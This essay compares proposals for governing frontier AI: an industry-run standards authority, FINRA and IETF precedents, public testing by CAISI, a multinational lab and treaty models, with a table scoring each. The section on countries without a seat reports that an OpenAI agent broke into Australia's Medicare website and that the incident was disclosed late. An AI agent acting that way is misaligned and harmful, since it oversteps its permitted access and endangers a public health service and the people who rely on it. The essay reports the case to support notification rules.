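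A right of appeal protects a developer from an evaluator that is careless or has ties to a rival. But the appeal panel has to see the evidence, so more people learn what a dangerous model can do. The developer should keep the weights private until the appeal is over, because nobody can recall them once they are published. The panel needs a short deadline, since a start-up might survive a 30-day appeal but not a year-long one.

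An end date would prevent a temporary permission from becoming permanent. The European exemption for car sales lasted 17 years before the Commission replaced it. But an end date can also remove protection that companies need. Congress did not renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act before it expired on 30 September 2025, so companies went without its antitrust exemption for about six weeks. An end date is a good condition for letting rivals coordinate, but it is less suitable for a legal duty to test models, because the danger won't end on a schedule.

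### What FINRA and the internet's engineers can teach

Federal law requires FINRA to admit any registered broker, except some with a record of misconduct. Applicants must meet 14 published standards, and FINRA normally has 180 days to decide. A rejected firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the Commission, and then to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that FINRA probably can't expel a firm until the Commission has had a chance to review the decision.

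These protections make it hard to exclude a competitor, but they don't prevent capture. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, ran the Nasdaq stock market and policed the firms that traded on it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. The gap between buying and selling prices therefore stayed at 25 cents or more, when competition might have cut it to 12.5 cents, a difference of $125 on a trade of 1,000 shares.

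In 1996 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that dealers had too much influence over the National Association of Securities Dealers, which had failed to police them properly. The association settled without admitting or denying this and agreed to spend another $100 million on oversight over five years. Two outsiders had discovered the problem in price data, and the Commission had the power to act on it. An AI standards body would need comparable data, such as published test results, or outsiders would have little chance of noticing if it favoured its founders.

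The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no formal members. Anyone can read its drafts, join a working group's mailing list and object. The groups decide by "rough consensus". Instead of counting votes, the chair judges whether the serious objections have been answered, which makes packing a meeting less effective. People can appeal decisions. Ten volunteers, drawn by lot, pick the leaders, and no more than two of the ten may work for the same employer.

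Large companies still have an advantage at the IETF, because they can pay engineers to spend years on its standards. A standard often takes two or three years to finish, which is far too slow for testing models due next spring. The IETF has no power to keep a product off the market, so companies have less to gain by capturing it. An AI standards body could use the same open process to draft its tests and leave enforcement to another institution. Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* quotes a speaker at a conference on AI standards who pointed out that open processes also let smaller firms rely on shared standards without building their own risk-management systems.

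### The body that lost its supervisor

Hassabis's July plan does fairly well on the six tests. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a board with a majority of independent technical experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and open source. The plan would cover open and closed frontier models from any country but exempt start-ups and academic systems. Labs would at first submit models for evaluation voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the evaluations had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market.

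The body that grew out of this plan has less outside control. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the three labs had first wanted federal oversight but now planned to set up an authority themselves. The Chinese financial site 金融界 added that talks about a partnership with the government had stalled (*谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构*, 2026). The authority would write rules for reporting incidents and decide who qualifies as an independent auditor. Without a supervisor, the three companies would set the conditions for their own auditors, and perhaps for their rivals' auditors too.

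### Standards based on evidence, and supervised talks

Under the heading "AI Needs Evidenced Standards, Not A Cartel", Gomez argues that scientific evidence should decide the rules, not a few executives, and that the public and government should lead, with industry as a consultant. Evidence does limit self-interest, because a lab can't use biological danger as an excuse to keep a model off the market if trials show that the model gives novices no real help.

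But evidence can't determine how much danger is acceptable. Suppose a trial shows that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 percent to 3 percent. Two regulators could read the trial correctly, yet one could call the result a tripling of the risk and the other a small increase. The labs also hold much of the evidence about their unreleased models. Gomez's standards would still need a public decision about acceptable risk and a way for outsiders to get the data.

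Hanley and Rao propose a temporary structure for safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Labs are already free to talk, and Mowshowitz writes in *AI #188* that the White House Accord gave them the go-ahead to agree on safety standards. The lawyers writing in Mondaq advise companies to keep such cooperation narrow, make business decisions independently, set rules for who can take part, and check whether the plan would exclude anyone. The labs could submit their plan to the Justice Department for a business review. The department publishes its replies, so a small developer could see what the labs intended to do.

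Supervised talks could start within months and would cover incident reports and common tests. The labs could not safely use them to agree to limit their pace, which would need a statute. The talks would therefore be a poor substitute for Amodei's whole plan, but a good way to begin the parts few people oppose.

### A public testing institute

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models for dangerous abilities and doesn't sell any of its own, so it gains nothing when a developer fails. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that government institutes are well placed to help write standards because they have technical staff and foreign contacts and can bring people together. Government institutes can also test open-weight models without the developer's consent.

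However, CAISI can't block a release, and a public institute depends on the politicians above it. Mowshowitz reported that the White House was cutting off Britain's AISI, CAISI's partner in testing Kimi K3. Public officials can also be thinking about their next job. The three labs have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about running their new authority.

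In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, "truly independent supervision" and breaking up the AI giants. Mandatory testing would give an institute like CAISI the power it lacks, but developers would then need an appeal and a deadline. These safeguards don't matter much now, when a bad result leads only to a critical report.

### A frontier lab owned by several countries

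The Oxford paper *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership that would give "bridge powers" a frontier lab of their own. These are countries with real strength in AI but too little computing power to stay at the frontier alone. The paper estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent.

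The members would build a few shared research centres and contribute money, computing power, data or staff. Appointed managers would run the partnership while the member states oversaw them, without waiting for every government to agree on every decision. The blueprint cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model for sharing costs. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

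Cost is the main obstacle. The blueprint projects that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, though its notes describe the projections as uncertain. The European Union has committed just over €20 billion to AI computing, enough for about one such cluster. Most of the chips would still come from American companies, so the US government could delay the project by restricting exports.

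Abecassis and colleagues doubt that bridge powers can rely on open-weight models instead. Llama's licence, for example, prohibits most military uses, and they expect security agencies to stop companies from publishing the most capable models. But the partnership they propose might not publish weights either. Its founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly, and the blueprint assumes licences only for illustration. Developers in countries outside the partnership could see it as another closed lab.

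The partnership would also add a competitor to the race, which in Gan's model makes a catastrophe somewhat more likely. Abecassis and colleagues hope that responsible practices would attract researchers and push other labs to improve. That might happen, but a government that had spent billions to catch up would be under pressure not to slow down.

Cohere is part of a smaller, commercial version of this idea. Canada and Germany formed a technology alliance in February 2026, and in September Cohere signed its merger agreement with Germany's Aleph Alpha. Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026) reported that the German retail group Schwarz had committed $600 million to Cohere's next funding round. That is about a tenth of the blueprint's estimated cost of a leading cluster in 2026. Cohere sells models that customers can run on their own systems,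 so it profits when governments worry about depending on American labs.

### How the alternatives score

A dash means that the proposal, as quoted or reported, does not cover the point.

| Arrangement | Published criteria | Open to any qualifying developer | Open-weight and public seats | Supervisor can overrule | Appeal | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's FINRA-style plan, July | – | Tests frontier models from any country; start-ups exempt | Yes, with an independent majority | Partly: government backing, but unclear powers | – | – |
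| The three labs' authority, September | Planned for auditors | – | – | No | – | – |
| Gomez's evidence-based standards | Yes: he faults the rating system for having none | Yes, in principle | Public involvement | Yes: government would lead | – | – |
| Supervised talks under existing law | Yes, if the Justice Department reviews the plan | Partly: lawyers advise rules on participation | – | Partly: officials can sue but not rewrite the plan | Through the courts | Yes, for Hanley and Rao |
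| Testing by CAISI | Partly: it publishes reports but has no legal pass mark | Yes: it can test any published model | No seats, but it is a public body | Yes: it belongs to the government | Little to appeal until it can block a release | No |
| Oxford blueprint | – | No: its members are states | Through member governments; open release undecided | Yes: member states | – | – |

The scores need careful reading because an arrangement with little power needs fewer safeguards. Supervised talks and CAISI do well partly because neither can keep a model off the market. The blueprint does badly partly because it describes a developer, and several of the scoring tests suit a regulator better. The labs' September authority has the worst score for the power it might gain. Even without a law, its tests could become a condition of doing business if insurers or large customers insisted on them.

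Combining the proposals would meet more of the criteria than any one of them alone. Engineers could draft the technical tests in an open forum, CAISI could apply them, and Congress could decide which results block a release and give developers a quick way to appeal. The labs would still supply much of the expertise but would not make the final decisions.

### Countries without a seat

At the G7 summit in June, Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate with other democracies. Brookings called the proposal self-serving but urged the G7 to accept it and make it enforceable. Because the United States is such a large market, a test required there would affect what every other country could buy. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* asks whether an industry-controlled body should make decisions that affect all of humanity.

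Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, makes a similar argument for the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. He writes that the labs asked the UN Security Council for rules while designing their own body to write them, and that the rest of the world was absent. He also objects that under the White House Accord, the auditors' reports go to a committee of each company's board and not to any public authority.

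His best example comes from Australia, a rich country and a close American ally. In June an OpenAI agent broke into the website of Medicare, the country's public health system. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Kenya or Bolivia could hardly expect better treatment. The case shows that foreign governments need a right to be told about incidents, but it doesn't show what other rules they would want. Some might prefer getting cheap open models soon to waiting for safer ones.

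Chinese responses, such as the Global Times attack on Amodei, have opposed American leadership of AI governance, but not international rules as such. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned against letting the technology become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), argues that security comes from broad access, not from technological barriers. Beijing's draft export licences for large models are hard to reconcile with that argument.

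Gomez says the world must confront the risks in a coordinated way. His essay *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice* (2026) presented the leaders at the June summit with a choice between "sovereign AI or digital serfdom". The coordination among democracies that he described afterwards would give Canada and Germany more influence, but it would still leave out China and most of the Global South. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a G7 standard could not provide the global response he calls for.

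### What a treaty could do

An industry body can bind only the companies that join it. A treaty binds governments, which can then pass laws that cover every company on their territory. A treaty can also give a vote to countries that have no frontier lab.

Tech Policy Press offers aviation as a precedent. In 1944 governments agreed to create the International Civil Aviation Organization, which replaced a patchwork of national rules with common standards. Each country, rather than the organization, certifies its own aircraft, and the others accept the certificate if it meets the common minimum. An AI treaty could work the same way, so a model that passed in Canada would not need another test in Japan. A small developer would then pay for one test instead of dozens.

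A treaty on incidents could be simpler and much quicker. Governments adopted a convention on nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl in 1986, and it came into force a month later. It requires a country to notify others if an accident may spread radiation across its borders. A similar convention for AI would have required the United States to warn Australia about the Medicare break-in once it knew about it, and the US government would have needed to make OpenAI report the break-in promptly.

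Existing forums can provide part of this coordination. The United Nations has a scientific panel of 40 researchers, which can give every country the same assessment of the risks but can't tell governments what to do. Brookings also lists a binding Council of Europe convention, completed in 2024 and open to countries outside Europe. The convention lets governments choose how far to apply its duties to private companies and doesn't require them to apply those duties to national security.

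Open-weight developers outside the member countries would be hard to cover. By the blueprint's figures, a treaty between the United States and the European Union would cover about 80 percent of the world's AI computing power. But most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, which has 15 percent. Airline safety standards are easier to enforce because officials can turn aircraft away at airports. A model's weights can cross a border as a file, and criminals can download and use them whether or not the model is certified.

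Members could still give developers a reason to seek certification. The Irish Examiner's *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI* notes that public purchasing accounts for roughly 13 percent of GDP in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and that governments can require safety tests in their contracts. Moonshot would then have a commercial reason to submit Kimi for testing, even if China never signed. Members could also let Moonshot vote on the tests without sharing security secrets with it. Neither step would stop a developer that did not care about those customers. A treaty without China could therefore improve the open-weight models that governments and businesses use, but it could not keep a dangerous one off the internet.
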